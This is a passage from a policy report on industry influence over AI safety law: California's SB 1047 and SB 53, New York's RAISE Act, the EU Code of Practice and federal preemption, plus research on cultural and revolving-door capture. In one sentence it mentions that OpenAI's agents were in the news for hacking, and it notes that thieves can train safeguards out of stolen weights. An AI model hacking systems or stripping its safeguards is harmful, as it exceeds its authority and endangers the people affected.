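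Industry clearly influenced these amendments. According to Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024), Wiener said he had "addressed core concerns from industry leaders" but had not met every request. It is less clear how much of that influence came from Anthropic, because start-up founders and open-source developers had also complained about the bill, and in July Wiener had said at the start-up incubator Y Combinator that he was open to dropping the new division.

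The changes helped the companies, but whether they hurt the public is debatable. Penalties that apply only once harm has occurred or is imminent are a weak defence against catastrophes, since a company that has caused one may be unable to pay for the damage. However, the published plans would have let outsiders check companies' promises, and some changes corrected mistakes. For instance, the original bill required developers to describe their tests before training a model, although developers usually work out which tests to run as they go.

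### The veto

The amendments did not persuade most of the industry to support the bill. OpenAI (2024) opposed it, arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier models, and did not request changes to the text. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024), writing for a coalition, asked Newsom to veto the bill and said no amendment could fix it. In a letter of 19 August published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), some members of Congress welcomed the amendments but still saw substantial problems with the bill.

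Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected to applying strict standards regardless of how risky a model's use was. He rejected OpenAI's main argument, writing that a California-only approach might well be warranted.

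His reason about smaller models doesn't fit well with the law he signed in 2025, which puts its main duties only on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Also, a law that misses some dangerous models still covers others. He may have changed his mind, or the reason may never have been decisive. But he had his own doubts before most of the letters arrived. At an AI symposium in May 2024, he warned legislators not to over-regulate or "chase a shiny object".

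The companies that wanted no law got what they asked for. Anthropic would have had to comply with the bill and still thought it was probably worth having, which is good evidence that the public lost something. The evidence that the companies caused the veto is weaker, because Newsom had doubts of his own and senior members of his party were urging a veto. He might have vetoed the bill even if no company had written to him.

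### SB 53

Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. One of its three leaders, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had opposed SB 1047. The group's June 2025 report favoured disclosure, incident reporting and independent evaluation, and Wiener drew on it for SB 53. In July a committee added a requirement for independent audits to the bill despite objections from technology companies, as Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported.

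By 5 September, the California bill no longer required audits. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed the late changes and wrote that the bill had been narrowed "to address opposition concerns". This is unusually direct evidence of influence because the legislature's own staff gave the reason. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, and the revenue threshold for the main duties rose from $100 million to $500 million. The bill also dropped whistleblower protection for contractors and the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. Instead of publishing their assessments of risks from models they use internally, developers would send the state confidential summaries.

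One change narrowed the requirement to report stolen models. The version of the bill that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed in July required developers to report any unauthorised access to a model's weights. The final text requires a report only if someone dies or is injured as a result, so the report cannot serve as a warning before someone is harmed. Thomas Woodside, a co-sponsor of the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that a thief who has the weights can train the safeguards out of the model.

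A requirement to report every minor intrusion might have swamped the state with trivial cases, so California had reason to narrow it. But New York's legislators had already found a better solution in the RAISE Act, passed that June, which required a report when an incident gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of serious harm. Concern about trivial reports therefore explains why California changed the clause, but not why it chose this version.

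It also doesn't explain the removal of the audits very well, because the governor's own experts had stressed independent evaluation. A better explanation is that Wiener, after one veto, wanted a bill that Newsom would sign. Wiener's spokesman said the changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. When the San Francisco Public Press asked who had made each edit, his staff said they couldn't answer.

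The companies' requests differed as much as they had in 2024:

- OpenAI wanted an alternative way to comply. Lehane (2025), writing to Newsom as the company's policy chief, asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. He also asked the state to exempt smaller developers.
- The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups wanted duties based on a model's risk instead of its developer's size. They also wanted 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty, and no special whistleblower rules for AI.
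- Anthropic gave Wiener technical help and endorsed the bill on 8 September, three days after the late amendments. Anthropic (2025) said it had considered the lessons of SB 1047.

OpenAI got little of its first request, which was for California to accept compliance with federal or European rules in place of its own. State officials may recognise federal rules that are at least as strict, but signing the European Code doesn't count. The Code demands more than SB 53 in some respects, including outside evaluation, so the request was not simply an attempt to weaken the law, but it would have left California dependent on other governments to enforce its safety rules. The trade groups' three requests failed, except that contractors lost protection. The trade groups and OpenAI also wanted opposite things on company size, so legislators could not have satisfied both.

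At least one late change did not favour industry. The July text defined a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or serious injuries. The final text lowered this to 50 after the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, asked Wiener in a hearing where the figure of 100 had come from.

SB 53 is closer to Anthropic's 2024 letter than the amended SB 1047 was, except on liability. Anthropic had called shared liability after a catastrophe the core of its proposal, but SB 53 does not address it. On this issue, the final law requires less of developers than Anthropic had said it would accept. If industry influence led to the omission, that influence came from other companies.

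### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with stricter terms than California's SB 53. A New York governor can agree to sign a bill on condition that legislators later amend it, through changes called chapter amendments (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). Governor Kathy Hochul did this in December. According to City & State (2025), her opening offer copied SB 53 almost word for word, and legislators first refused it, then won back some of what they had lost.

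| Subject | RAISE as passed, June 2025 | SB 53 | RAISE as agreed, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply to | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
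| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes | No | No |
| New state office | No | No | Yes, with fees from developers |

New York has less written evidence of companies' requests than California. Andrews, reporting for the IAPP, attributes the weaker text to pressure from the technology industry, and the sponsors said large companies had spent millions on lobbying (New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025)). The best evidence of industry influence is indirect. Hochul offered California's text, which already contained concessions to industry.

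Hochul gave a different reason. She wrote in her approval message that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025). She may also have had federal policy in mind. Eight days before she signed, President Trump had ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with a "minimally burdensome" national standard, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). Opponents of state AI laws complain that they form a patchwork, and that complaint is harder to make about two states with matching rules. Hochul might have made the same first offer even if no company had contacted her.

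Industry obtained a penalty one-tenth the size of the original and the removal of the ban on risky releases. Both changes weakened the protections the legislature had intended for the public, but the public still gained a law where it had none, with stricter reporting rules than California's. The technology industry opposed the result, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs AI Curbs Bill Opposed by Tech Industry* (2025). In Carpenter and Moss's terms, this is weak capture at most.

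### Illinois and OpenAI's change of side

Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, included the independent audits that California had dropped. Companies and trade groups had fought audits in California, but OpenAI backed the Illinois law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, so Illinois legislators did not overrule the whole industry.

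In August 2026 OpenAI went further and asked California to strengthen SB 53. It describes its strategy as "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible rules that eventually become the national standard. An interviewee told Fortune (2026) that the extra staff and monitoring would burden smaller developers and protect companies like OpenAI from competition. A year earlier, OpenAI had warned Newsom against placing such burdens on smaller companies.

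OpenAI may have wanted to keep out competitors, but it had other possible motives. Its agents had been in the news for hacking, and it had paused some of its training runs for safety reasons. It may also have expected a national law to follow the state laws and wanted to help write it. A request for stricter rules could be entry-barrier capture if the new duties fell on small developers, but it is not corrosive capture.

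### Europe's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act left the details of its rules for general-purpose models to a code of practice. The Commission's AI Office appointed independent experts to draft it, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Nearly 1,000 companies, academics and campaign groups took part. The experts published three drafts, in November and December 2024 and March 2025, and the final version in July 2025.

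All participants could comment on the drafts, but model developers also had their own workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, complained in April 2025 that this gave the companies privileged access. The workshops had a practical purpose, because the Code would achieve little if no developer could follow it or would sign it. They also let the companies explain their objections in detail, while other groups mostly sent written comments.

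Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, said in February 2025 that the draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI was a step in the wrong direction, and objected to its terms on copyright and outside testing. The final code still requires signatories to bring in independent evaluators for the riskiest models, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched and found nobody qualified. The second exception could apply often, since few organisations can do this work.

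The list of risks changed more. Early drafts required every signatory to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination, but the March draft made this optional. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested. The final Code names four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also consider fundamental rights when they look for other risks.

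Narrowing the list suited the companies, which had complained that the Code went beyond the Act. The drafters also had a legal reason to narrow it, because the Act defines systemic risk as risk specific to the most capable models, and much weaker systems can discriminate. The final list kept everything important for preventing catastrophe but lost a good deal of what mattered to people concerned mainly with discrimination.

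Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, and its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta's refusal suggests that it did not get the text it wanted.

Efforts to delay the EU AI Act had mixed results. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission refused, but in November it proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, by up to 16 months. Industry had asked for a delay, but there was also a good administrative reason for one, because the technical standards companies needed to comply were late. The proposal left the duties on frontier developers in force, and the Commission's power to fine them began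 on schedule in August 2026.

### Attempts to override the states

In March 2025 OpenAI asked the Trump administration to relieve developers of state AI laws if they cooperated voluntarily with the federal government. Two months later, the House of Representatives passed a tax and spending bill that would have banned the enforcement of state AI laws for ten years without replacing them with a federal safety law. If industry lobbying caused the ban, it would have been the clearest case of corrosive capture in American AI policy under the test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*.

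Forty state attorneys general from both parties opposed the proposed ban on state AI laws, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Anthropic also opposed the ban, and Amodei called it too blunt in a newspaper article that June. Republican leaders tried again in the autumn by attaching preemption to the annual defence bill, but dropped the idea in December. Trump issued his executive order within days. An executive order can't override state law, but a president can use one to threaten states with lawsuits.

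Supporters of preemption argued publicly that 50 sets of state rules would slow American companies down while Chinese companies ignored them. Lehane had made this argument to Newsom, saying it would be as if California had burdened its aerospace companies during the space race. The argument is stronger against conflicting state laws than against similar ones. It also doesn't justify removing state rules without a national replacement, which the House voted to do.

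The 2026 bills are harder to judge because they offered a replacement for state laws. The House draft combined preemption with its own duties and audits, and its maximum penalty for one day matched California's for one violation. A state that lost its law under that draft might end up with better protection, but it would lose the ability to go further, which Illinois had just shown to be useful.

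### Anthropic's leaked bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Their objections concerned three provisions:

- Evaluators would not need a licence, unlike auditors under the House draft. Without licensing, a developer could choose a lenient evaluator more easily.
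- The government could block a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials would have to meet that standard at the moment when they knew least about the model.
- The bill would have overridden some state laws.

Anthropic answered the third objection by saying that the wording was "not precise enough" and promising to rewrite it. This is plausible, because Amodei wrote in November that he wanted federal rules to be mainly a floor, but a company would say the same thing if critics had caught it asking for too much. The next version of the text will be better evidence of Anthropic's intent than its explanation.

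Careless drafting is a less likely explanation for the standard for blocking a model. In its 2024 letter on SB 1047, Anthropic proposed that the state could act before any harm only over safety plans and "imminent, catastrophic risks to public safety". The company has wanted a high bar for early government action for at least two years. It may sincerely believe that officials would misuse a lower one, but the high bar would also benefit Anthropic, which releases frontier models several times a year.

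Congress has not passed the leaked bill, so it has not caused a public loss. Researchers usually have to infer what a company wanted from its public statements, but this bill contains the company's preferred wording. If a later federal bill has the same standard for blocking a model, researchers can ask its sponsors where the standard came from.

### How much of this was capture

In these cases, industry influence is easier to establish than public loss. The late changes to SB 53 come closest to corrosive capture. The legislature's staff attributed them to the opposition, companies gained lower penalties and no audits, and the public lost early warning of stolen models. The weakened reporting clause alone is a plausible example of capture under Wei and colleagues' definition.

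Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture requires a repeated shift toward industry's interests, which the laws do not clearly show. New York copied several of California's concessions in 2025 but kept its 72-hour deadline, and Illinois brought back audits in 2026. State law has become stricter on the whole since SB 53. That is hard to reconcile with an industry that controls its own regulation, though it would fit one that gets some of the changes it asks for.

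Both governors were also more cautious about regulation than their legislatures, and legislators gave way partly because a governor could veto the whole bill. A company that wants a weaker law then needs to persuade only the governor. A governor's own views and industry pressure are therefore not always separate explanations for why a law was weakened, because companies may have had more success with the official who already agreed with them.

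| Request | Who made it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Abolish SB 1047's Frontier Model Division | Anthropic | Granted, with some powers moved elsewhere |
| Veto SB 1047 | California Chamber of Commerce and its coalition | Granted |
| Limit penalties under SB 1047 before harm occurs | Anthropic | Partly granted |
| Drop SB 1047's checks on cloud customers | Anthropic | Refused in 2024, but SB 53 left them out |
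| Exempt smaller developers from SB 53 | OpenAI | Largely granted |
| Accept the EU Code or a federal agreement as compliance with SB 53 | OpenAI | Mostly refused |
| Base SB 53 on model risk instead of company size | California Chamber of Commerce and trade groups | Refused |
| Allow 60 days to correct violations of SB 53 | California Chamber of Commerce and trade groups | Refused |
| Remove outside testing from the EU Code | Google | Refused, with exceptions added |
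| Pause the EU AI Act for two years | Airbus, Mistral and other European companies | Refused for general-purpose models; the Commission proposed a shorter delay for high-risk uses |
| Relieve developers of state AI laws | OpenAI | Refused by Congress so far |
| Make it hard for the federal government to block a model | Anthropic | Undecided |

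## Shared careers, social networks and status

Officials sometimes side with an industry without any donation or lobbying letter, because they know, admire or identify with the people who work in it. The legal scholar James Kwak called this cultural capture in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), and used it to explain why American bank regulators so often agreed with the banks in the two decades before the 2008 crisis, although nobody had shown that the banks were paying them to. Cultural capture overlaps with cognitive capture, in which regulators come to see a problem as the industry does, but Kwak focuses more on social ties than on the information regulators receive.

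Kwak accepts that cultural capture often operates where several policies are defensible and nobody can say which best serves the public, so it is not necessarily capture in the strict sense.

### Identity, status and relationships

Regulators are more likely to accept a position from someone they see as a member of their own group. Psychologists study this effect with "minimal groups", which they form at random or by some trivial trait. In one experiment that Kwak cites, participants still gave more money to members of their own group, rewarded them more readily and punished them less. Another found more trust within groups. Swiss officer trainees, whom the army had assigned to platoons at random, also trusted members of their own platoon more than members of others, and were more trustworthy towards them.

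People belong to several groups at once, and the one a regulator has in mind affects which arguments she is open to. Two bank supervisors may both want borrowers to be better off, but one who thinks of herself as a steward of efficient markets will be more open to the argument that unlimited late fees make credit cheaper than one who thinks of herself as a defender of ordinary borrowers.

People with high status can get better treatment even when they have done nothing to earn it. Experimenters gave participants a trivia quiz and named some of them "stars", supposedly for their scores but in effect at random. Other players then offered the stars more money in a bargaining game. High-status players also got better deals in experimental markets, even when everyone could see that the experimenters had assigned status by chance. People also copy the opinions of those they admire, particularly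 on subjects they find hard to judge. Before the financial crisis, bankers had wealth, glamour and the support of Nobel laureates in economics. Regulators who could not follow the mathematics of a new risk model had to decide whom to trust, and could easily go by prestige.

Relationships matter because people care what others think of them, especially others they will meet again. How fast supermarket cashiers worked depended on how productive the colleagues behind them were, but only when their shifts often overlapped. Kwak's example from government is the blogger Steve Randy Waldman, who attended a meeting with US Treasury officials in 2009. The Treasury gave its guests only cookies, but Waldman wrote afterwards that he had been "corrupted, a little".

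Consumer groups could in principle build the same relationships, but they rarely have the staff to visit an agency month after month. Gary Gensler, who chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, said in 2011 that probably more than 90% of its 475 meetings over five months had been with large institutions or corporations.

The experiments show that identity and status can sway people who have no material reason to be swayed. They don't show how large the effect is on a regulator, who has months to decide, must give reasons, and may have to defend them in court. Kwak doesn't claim to know how large it is.

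### The banks and their supervisors

In 1992 a Californian, Barbara Smiley, sued Citibank over late fees that were illegal in her state. During the case, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervised national banks, proposed a regulation that classified late fees as interest. Under federal law, that meant Citibank had to follow only the rules of South Dakota, where it had placed its credit card business. Twenty-five states supported Smiley, but the Supreme Court deferred to the agency. In 2003 the agency proposed to override more state law and received over 2,700 comments. Most of the individually written ones opposed the plan, but the agency kept the central provision.

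Regulators who behave like this may not be doing so for personal gain. Kwak notes that 148 former employees of financial regulators registered as lobbyists from 2009 to mid-2010, so the two sides were in a sense the same people at different stages of their careers. He also describes how staff setting up the new consumer protection bureau visited a large financial institution in 2010. An executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. The person replied, "No, I'm one of you," and said they worked for the bank's usual regulator.

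Kwak uses the Environmental Protection Agency as a counterexample. People tend to join it because they want to protect the environment, and that identity makes them harder for polluters to win over. Before 2010, no federal banking regulator had consumer protection as its main purpose, so few people became bank regulators to protect consumers.

David Beim of Columbia University reviewed the New York Federal Reserve's supervision of banks in 2009 and reported that a number of people there thought supervisors showed "excessive deference to banks", according to an interview with Kwak in ProMarket. That is good evidence of a deferential attitude, but it doesn't show whether the attitude came from admiration, friendship or a sincere belief that the banks were right.

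Kwak writes that it will usually be impossible to prove that cultural capture decided an outcome, because there are always several explanations for why someone holds a belief. Bank deregulation, for example, also had support from academic economists and think tanks, and presidents who favoured it appointed regulators who already agreed. Since people have always cared about status and friendship, those motives alone can't explain why regulation loosened when it did. Kwak thinks they became more powerful as finance grew more complex and the gap between bankers' and officials' pay widened.

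### Looking for the effect in real regulators

The most direct test is *I Just Cannot Get You Out of My Head* (Veltrop and de Haan, 2014), which analysed 254 replies to an anonymous survey of supervisors at the Netherlands' two financial regulators. To measure identification with the financial sector, the survey had respondents rate statements such as "when someone criticizes the financial sector, it feels like a personal insult" on a seven-point scale. Respondents also reported how strongly they identified with being a supervisor, how long they had worked in finance, and how their boss would rate their work.

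Supervisors who had spent longer in the industry identified with it more (standardised coefficient 0.18), and those who identified with it more gave themselves lower ratings (−0.17). The link between identification and lower ratings disappeared among those with a strong professional identity as supervisors. Identification with the industry did not fade with years spent at the regulator, which suggests that a cooling-off period between jobs would not remove it.

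These effects are small. People with about six more years in the industry scored less than a fifth of a point higher on identification, and each additional point of identification was associated with a performance score roughly a tenth of a point lower. The simple correlation between identification and performance was only −0.05, indistinguishable from zero. The negative result emerged once Veltrop and de Haan controlled for professional identity, since people who identified with one group tended to identify with both. They did not measure leniency. They measured performance by asking respondents to guess their boss's opinion, and those guesses were only weakly related to formal reviews (a correlation of 0.17). The study is better evidence that people bring an identity with them from industry than that they then treat the industry leniently.

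*Cultural Capture in Black and White* (Kwak, 2016) describes one case in which regulators' reasoning was documented. In 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued Goldman Sachs and one of its employees, Fabrice Tourre, over a mortgage investment called ABACUS. James Kidney, a veteran SEC lawyer, had wanted to pursue senior executives as well. In emails that became public through Kidney, Reid Muoio, who led the team on complex mortgage securities, described the people usually involved in such cases as "good people who have done one bad thing". Kidney warned colleagues against adopting the thinking of the people who had designed the products.

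Muoio's email is unusually good evidence of sympathy with a whole class of defendants. But the account came from the lawyer who had lost the argument, and Kwak could not judge whether the SEC would have won the broader case. If it would have lost, the narrower case may have been the right choice for reasons other than sympathy. Kwak "completely" concedes that the causes are difficult to separate.

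### Whether the revolving door makes regulators softer

The revolving door is the movement of staff between a regulator or government and the firms it oversees. It could lead to capture through identity, as in the Dutch survey, or through ambition, if officials treat a firm well because they hope to work there. Ambition is easier to test because researchers can see where officials went to work next.

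Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, studied more than a million applications to the US Patent and Trademark Office. Examiners there decide whether to grant a patent, and many later leave for the law firms that file the applications. Within each specialist unit, applications reach examiners more or less at random, so an examiner cannot simply pick the easy ones from a favoured firm. Tabakovic and Wollmann compared how the same examiner treated different firms:

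- Examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them.
- They granted 6.2 to 11% more to other firms in the same postal district as the eventual employer, which might also have been hoping to recruit.
- The favouritism was strongest in years when firms were hiring.
- Patents that went to an examiner's future employer received 21 to 27% fewer citations from later patents, a common sign of lower quality.

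The leniency weakened in recessions, which suggests ambition more than identity, since fellow feeling should not depend on the economy. Examiners who later left for a firm were also more generous to firms near their old university, while those who stayed at the patent office were not. A general fondness for people from that area would have affected both groups. Even so, Tabakovic and Wollmann caution that a tacit understanding or a social norm would produce the same pattern in the data as an explicit deal.

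*Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) followed the careers of 336 SEC trial lawyers across 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. Lawyers who left for private firms should have been softer if they were courting future employers and tougher if they were advertising their skill. Overall, the results suggest that they were advertising their skill, though there was some evidence that they were courting employers.

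Michael Smallberg, an investigator at the watchdog POGO, fairly objected in The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts S.E.C* that the data cover only cases that reached litigation, while his group had found contact between current and former SEC staff long before that stage. The study therefore misses lawyers who never open a case. Robert Khuzami, the enforcement chief who had sided against Kidney over ABACUS, cited research on SEC lawyers' careers to defend the revolving door, according to POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm*.

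The career choices of SEC lawyers suggest that identity matters. They could use the same skills at firms that sue companies on behalf of investors, but in practice they go to firms that defend companies. Revenue per lawyer is comparable at both kinds of firm, so money doesn't explain the choice very well. A researcher writing in ProMarket notes that lawyers do move between government and private enforcement in other fields, such as civil rights and environmental law.

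Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, found the research on departing SEC staff inconclusive and argued for looking elsewhere. Their concern, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025), is that the heads of the agency's divisions bring cultural biases with them. Across the literature, the effect of industry jobs on officials seems to depend on what future employers reward and how much discretion the officials have. Patent examiners have wide discretion in practice because busy supervisors approve most of their decisions with little scrutiny, and the firms that hire them benefit when examiners are generous in granting patents. Law firms that defend companies, by contrast, want lawyers who have shown that they can win.

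### Who has moved between AI companies and governments

AI meets nearly all the conditions that Kwak lists as favourable to cultural capture. The industry has high status and a social purpose that officials can admire, the questions it raises are technical, and officials and people in the industry have similar backgrounds. In the ProMarket interview, Kwak said that technology was a likely place to find cultural capture, but that technology companies often face well-organised opponents.

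The table lists some of the best-known moves, all of them between public positions that the people or their employers announced.

| Person | Government role | Industry role |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving | Chief scientist, Britain's AI Security Institute | Earlier a researcher at OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
| Jade Leung | Chief technology officer of the British institute, later the prime minister's AI adviser | Earlier led governance work at OpenAI |
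| Ian Hogarth | First chair of the British institute | Investor in AI start-ups |
| Paul Christiano | Head of AI safety at the American institute from 2024 | Earlier led research at OpenAI on making language models follow human intentions |
| Elizabeth Kelly | First director of the American institute | Joined Anthropic in 2025 |
| David Sacks | White House adviser on AI from 2025 | Venture capitalist |
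| Sriram Krishnan | White House adviser on AI policy from 2025 | Earlier a partner at Andreessen Horowitz |
| Michael Kratsios | Director of the White House science office from 2025 | Earlier an executive at Scale AI, which supplies training data to developers |
| Paul Nakasone | Director of the National Security Agency until 2024 | Joined OpenAI's board in 2024 |
| Tarun Chhabra | Technology official at the National Security Council under President Biden | Works on national security policy at Anthropic |
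| Rishi Sunak | British prime minister until 2024 | Adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft from 2025 |

Wei and colleagues add two earlier examples. Cédric O, a former French minister, helped found the developer Mistral and then lobbied for a clause in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company. A senior aide to Chuck Schumer, then majority leader of the US Senate, became a policy executive at Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. Both companies had a well-connected person and some success, but Microsoft's two seats gave it only access, and the final Act did not exempt Mistral altogether.

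The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 disagreed about how much the revolving door mattered in AI. Seven worried about the influence of status, for example on politicians who wanted to be near a fashionable chief executive. None suggested that regulators identified with the AI industry as bank supervisors had with banks. Where shared identity mattered, it was mostly party loyalty. Most of the moves in the table came after those interviews.

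The testing institutes have reason to recruit from developers, since few other people have worked on the most capable models, but they cannot offer comparable pay. The American centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic alone spent the equivalent of more than a third of the American centre's annual funding on federal lobbying.

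Staff who came from developers' safety teams probably resemble the environmental regulators in Kwak's counterexample more than the bank supervisors. Many of them joined government because they were worried about the technology. Their former colleagues are other safety researchers, whose work they may trust too readily even if they don't care about the company's profits. They may also share those colleagues' priorities and pay more attention to catastrophes than to harms such as discrimination. Either bias could weaken a regulator, though neither fits the usual picture of an official who wants to please an industry.

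Career incentives are also hard to predict here. A tester who finds a dangerous ability that the developer missed has shown employers a valuable skill, much as the SEC's litigators did. Companies value an official who writes rules more for contacts and inside knowledge, which leniency might help to preserve. No study has compared the decisions of AI officials who later joined developers with those of officials who did not. Such a study would need a record of many similar decisions, but the American centre evaluates few models and has stopped publishing its results. The British institute cannot forbid a release, so its staff have few favours to offer a developer in return for a job.

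### Investors on one side, safety philanthropies on the other

Critics of AI policy describe two networks, and members of each accuse officials of belonging to the other. One consists of investors who want light regulation. Krishnan came to the White House from Andreessen Horowitz, whose founders helped fund Leading the Future, and Sacks was also an investor. The administration's attempts to block state AI laws suited many people in this network.

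The other network grew out of the AI safety community, the researchers and donors who worry most about catastrophic risks. Its largest funder has been Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which mainly gives away the money of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has funded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places fellows with technical expertise in congressional offices and federal agencies, and in 2023 it gave more than $15 million to RAND, a research organisation that has long advised the government. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, and Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy, now works there.

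The Center for AI Safety, also funded by Open Philanthropy, backed California's SB 1047 through its lobbying arm. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, advised Elon Musk's company xAI and had co-founded Gray Swan, which sells AI security testing. He gave up his stake in Gray Swan in 2024 after critics pointed out that the bill might bring it customers. Some research on capture has ties to the same network, as RAND's ethics committee approved the interviews by Wei and colleagues.

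Wei and colleagues also heard concerns about companies paying for technical staff in government. One interviewee thought that extra expertise in congressional offices made the most extreme forms of regulation less likely. Fellows funded by a charity might push in the opposite direction. In both cases, the office gets help it could not otherwise afford, and the funder influences who provides it.

Both charges are harder to prove because presidents and legislators choose advisers who already agree with them. Before Krishnan or Sacks had a government job, the 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI. Biden's officials likewise sought out people who took AI risk seriously. When policy matches the advisers' opinions, that alone does not show that the advisers changed it.

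The networks are also less united than the accusations imply. Anthropic and safety advocates disagreed over both SB 1047 and the company's leaked federal bill. Some investors have also been inconsistent about regulation. Masnick (2026), a technology commentator, notes that some who had accused Biden of wanting to shut down powerful models cheered when the Trump administration restricted one of Anthropic's. Masnick is hostile to these investors, but group loyalty or a financial interest in Anthropic's rivals would explain the change better than a settled view about regulation.

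Contact between the US government and industry has recently become closer. *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Chris Fall, the head of the American testing centre, resigned in July 2026, leaving it without a permanent director. *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned* (Collins, 2026) reported that nobody had given a reason. Fall's predecessor had lasted only days. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had since been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials there could mute the centre's findings to please the industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre money and attention. So far there is no public example of an altered finding.

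### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Awe of the AI industry cannot by itself explain how officials treat its leading companies, because the Trump administration has treated Anthropic very differently from its rivals. The company had a Pentagon contract and former national security officials on its staff, but it wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any such restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

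A second conflict followed in June, when the Commerce Department placed export controls on two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut off access to both. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to concerns about Fable 5's vulnerabilities (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). According to Masnick, the warning had come from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. By 1 July the department was ready to lift the controls (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*).

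These disputes count against the idea that hiring former officials reliably secures goodwill. Anthropic's best-known recruits came from the Biden administration, so their contacts were less useful after 2024, which fits what Wei and colleagues heard about party loyalty. The disputes don't prove that officials are close to Anthropic's competitors, since the vulnerability may have been serious and there is no public evidence that a rival asked for either measure. But uneven treatment is still a risk, because a government that can restrict one company's models over a quarrel can also spare another's as a favour.

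The courts have examined the officials' motives, which rarely happens when the relationship is friendly. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation of Anthropic, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation 2–1, accepting the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. That ruling still stood in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The California decision is the clearest finding so far that a relationship between officials and an AI developer, in this case a hostile one, changed a government decision.

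## Dependence on the industry's information and framing

Officials can distrust a company and still depend on it for facts. AI developers know more than anyone in government about how their models work and what safeguards cost, so officials who write safety rules get much of their information from the companies that must follow them. This dependence can skew a rule in the companies' favor even without donations, friendships or job offers. It can also affect which problems officials think need a rule.

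### Seeing the problem as the industry does

Cognitive capture means that regulators come to see a problem as the industry sees it, without bribery or bad faith. The economist Willem Buiter accused the US Federal Reserve of this in August 2008, at its annual conference in Jackson Hole, saying its officials had absorbed Wall Street's goals and view of reality almost by osmosis. Adair Turner, who became chairman of Britain's Financial Services Authority a month later, came to a similar view of his own agency. His 2009 review of the crisis attributed the agency's light supervision partly to a belief that markets correct themselves and that a bank's managers judge its risks better than officials can. Turner blamed the intellectual mood of the time more than pressure from any bank.

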